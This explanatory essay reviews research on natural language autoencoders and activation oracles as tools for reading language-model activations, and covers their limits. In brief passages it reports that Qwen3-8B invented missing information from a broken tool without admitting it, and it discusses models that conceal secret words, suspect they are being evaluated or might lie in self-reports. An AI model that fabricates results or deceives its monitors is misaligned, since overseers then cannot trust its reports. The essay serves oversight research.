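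Differences between layers suggest that the activations mattered. Translations from just before the middle of the model mentioned biases in scoring systems, while those from a later layer named individual biases but not the general idea. Earlier work with other tools had found the same pattern. If the verbalizer had relied only on its own knowledge, its translations would have been less likely to show it. A stricter test would be to use the same verbalizer to translate activations from an unaltered Haiku.

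Two later studies provide a partial reply. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), the second of whom also worked on the original method, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read translations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The translations therefore contained information that Qwen had encoded but could not report directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader could have recovered this information from the input, and it was not privileged in the strict sense.

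Models fine-tuned to keep a secret word are a better test, because a verbalizer made for the original model would not have learned the word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and translated the difference into text. This revealed the word for most of the models they tested, which suggests that the word most likely came from the activations.

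### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a translation that depends on the activation can misdescribe what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective cannot detect this error. They imagine a translation that makes two claims. The first is that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If someone replaced the second with a false claim about the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim was true.

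Anthropic's deletion test does not answer this objection because it covered only claims about the text. The steering experiments come closer to answering it because they compare an edited description with what the model does next. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection but question the interpretation. A vector made from the statement that even numbers are penalised might act like an extra instruction in the prompt. The state it changes could be a belief about the reward, a record of the task instructions or a tendency to choose certain numbers, and all three would respond to the vector in the same way.

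They raise the same objection to Anthropic's evidence that translations can reveal when a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted transcripts in which at least one of 50 translated tokens mentioned an evaluation. Among 50 ordinary coding conversations, 2 did, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 real evaluations, and on 7 of these 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested raised or lowered the rate, and making the prompts more realistic tended to lower it.

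These tests show that the translations respond to something that differs between evaluations and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. They also note that checking a translation by other means is hardest for hidden goals and deception, where the translation would be most useful.

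Šekrst and Geld propose that users separate the part of a translation that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does, test the second part by intervention before relying on it in an audit, and report how often the checkable claims are false. By this standard, the attribution graph supports "the model stored 491" and "the model used the stored 491", while the mention of deception remains a hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers already treat translations as hypotheses and used independent methods in their case studies. Their complaint is partly about how others will read the results, since Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presented the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text.

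Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a mathematical version of the objection. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "penalty" where it should write "reward", and the reconstructor always reversed the swap. Every reconstruction would be just as good, but a human reader would be misled each time. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses part of this problem by also scoring explanations with a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbalizer.

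Denamganaï also tested a claim about a model's own processing, which the study of false claims had not covered. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, the hint had caused the answer. In the comparison cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of conversation look alike, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the hint caused the answer.

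A probe on the activation just before the answer could tell them apart fairly well, with scores of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 translations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and monitors did little better with these translations than with translations from unrelated cases. The translations therefore omitted information that was in the activation. Denamganaï examined only one token position in each conversation, so translations elsewhere might have mentioned the hint.

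Bazzani and Mossing also found that extra training and better designs did not help translations reveal whether a hint had misled Qwen3-8B. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, though the models and hints were different.

They had more success with a case that resembles the misreported tool result. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the conversations in which it invented the missing information without admitting it. Some translations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". When Qwen had invented nothing, translations suggested fabrication only about 1% of the time. The 491 case lacks this kind of control, although the results here varied a lot between copies of the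 verbalizer trained in the same way.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded the verbalizer for specific, correct claims and penalised it for false ones. They kept this stage short because applying the reward throughout training mostly made the verbalizer vague. The reward covered claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised, so the training did not directly encourage the verbalizer to make them accurate.

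### Asking a question instead

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model being studied suspects a test. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, and it needs no reconstructor. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles matched specialised tools at describing how fine-tuning had changed certain models, and that they improved as researchers added more kinds of training data.

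An investigator can ask an oracle about a specific claim, but the question may suggest the answer. For example, asking whether the model thought its user was Russian suggests "Russian". In the case of the unexpected Russian replies, the verbalizer's output included this idea without such a prompt, which makes it stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle explained an answer about electronic locks with an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

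Oracles also had trouble with questions like the one about 491. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes asking an oracle to predict a model's answers to arithmetic problems before the model wrote them. The oracle made up numbers regardless of the problem. When asked whether the model would answer A or B, it scored 0.55, barely above chance.

The simplest alternative to translating activations is to ask the model itself, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer translation. First, a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, so its answer may describe a suspicion that formed only when someone asked. Martorell and Bianchi's finding that asking about a state shifts it supports this concern. Second, a deceptive model might lie. The verbalizer has no incentive to do so, though it can still be wrong.

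In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai compared all three approaches on Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts from three evaluations. The model's own reports identified the situation as an evaluation more often than the oracle or the translations, which did so in less than 5% of cases. But every prompt came from an evaluation, so a model inclined to suspect one would do well. The self-report question also mentioned that the situation might be an evaluation, while the verbalizer received no question.

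Bai's oracle made an unusual attribution error when explaining one of its answers. It cited a "structured format" and the mention of a specific layer, which came from the oracle's own prompt rather than the conversation. That prompt contains placeholder tokens and states which layer the activation comes from. Oracles that other researchers had trained on more varied tasks did not show this problem.

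In a separate test, Qwen wrote short stories, and Bai compared them with predictions drawn from translations of the prompts. About 61% of the predictions matched the stories. The translations did not answer more than 95% of Bai's prepared questions about the stories. So if a translation does not mention a plan, a motive or a hint, that is poor evidence that the model did not represent it.
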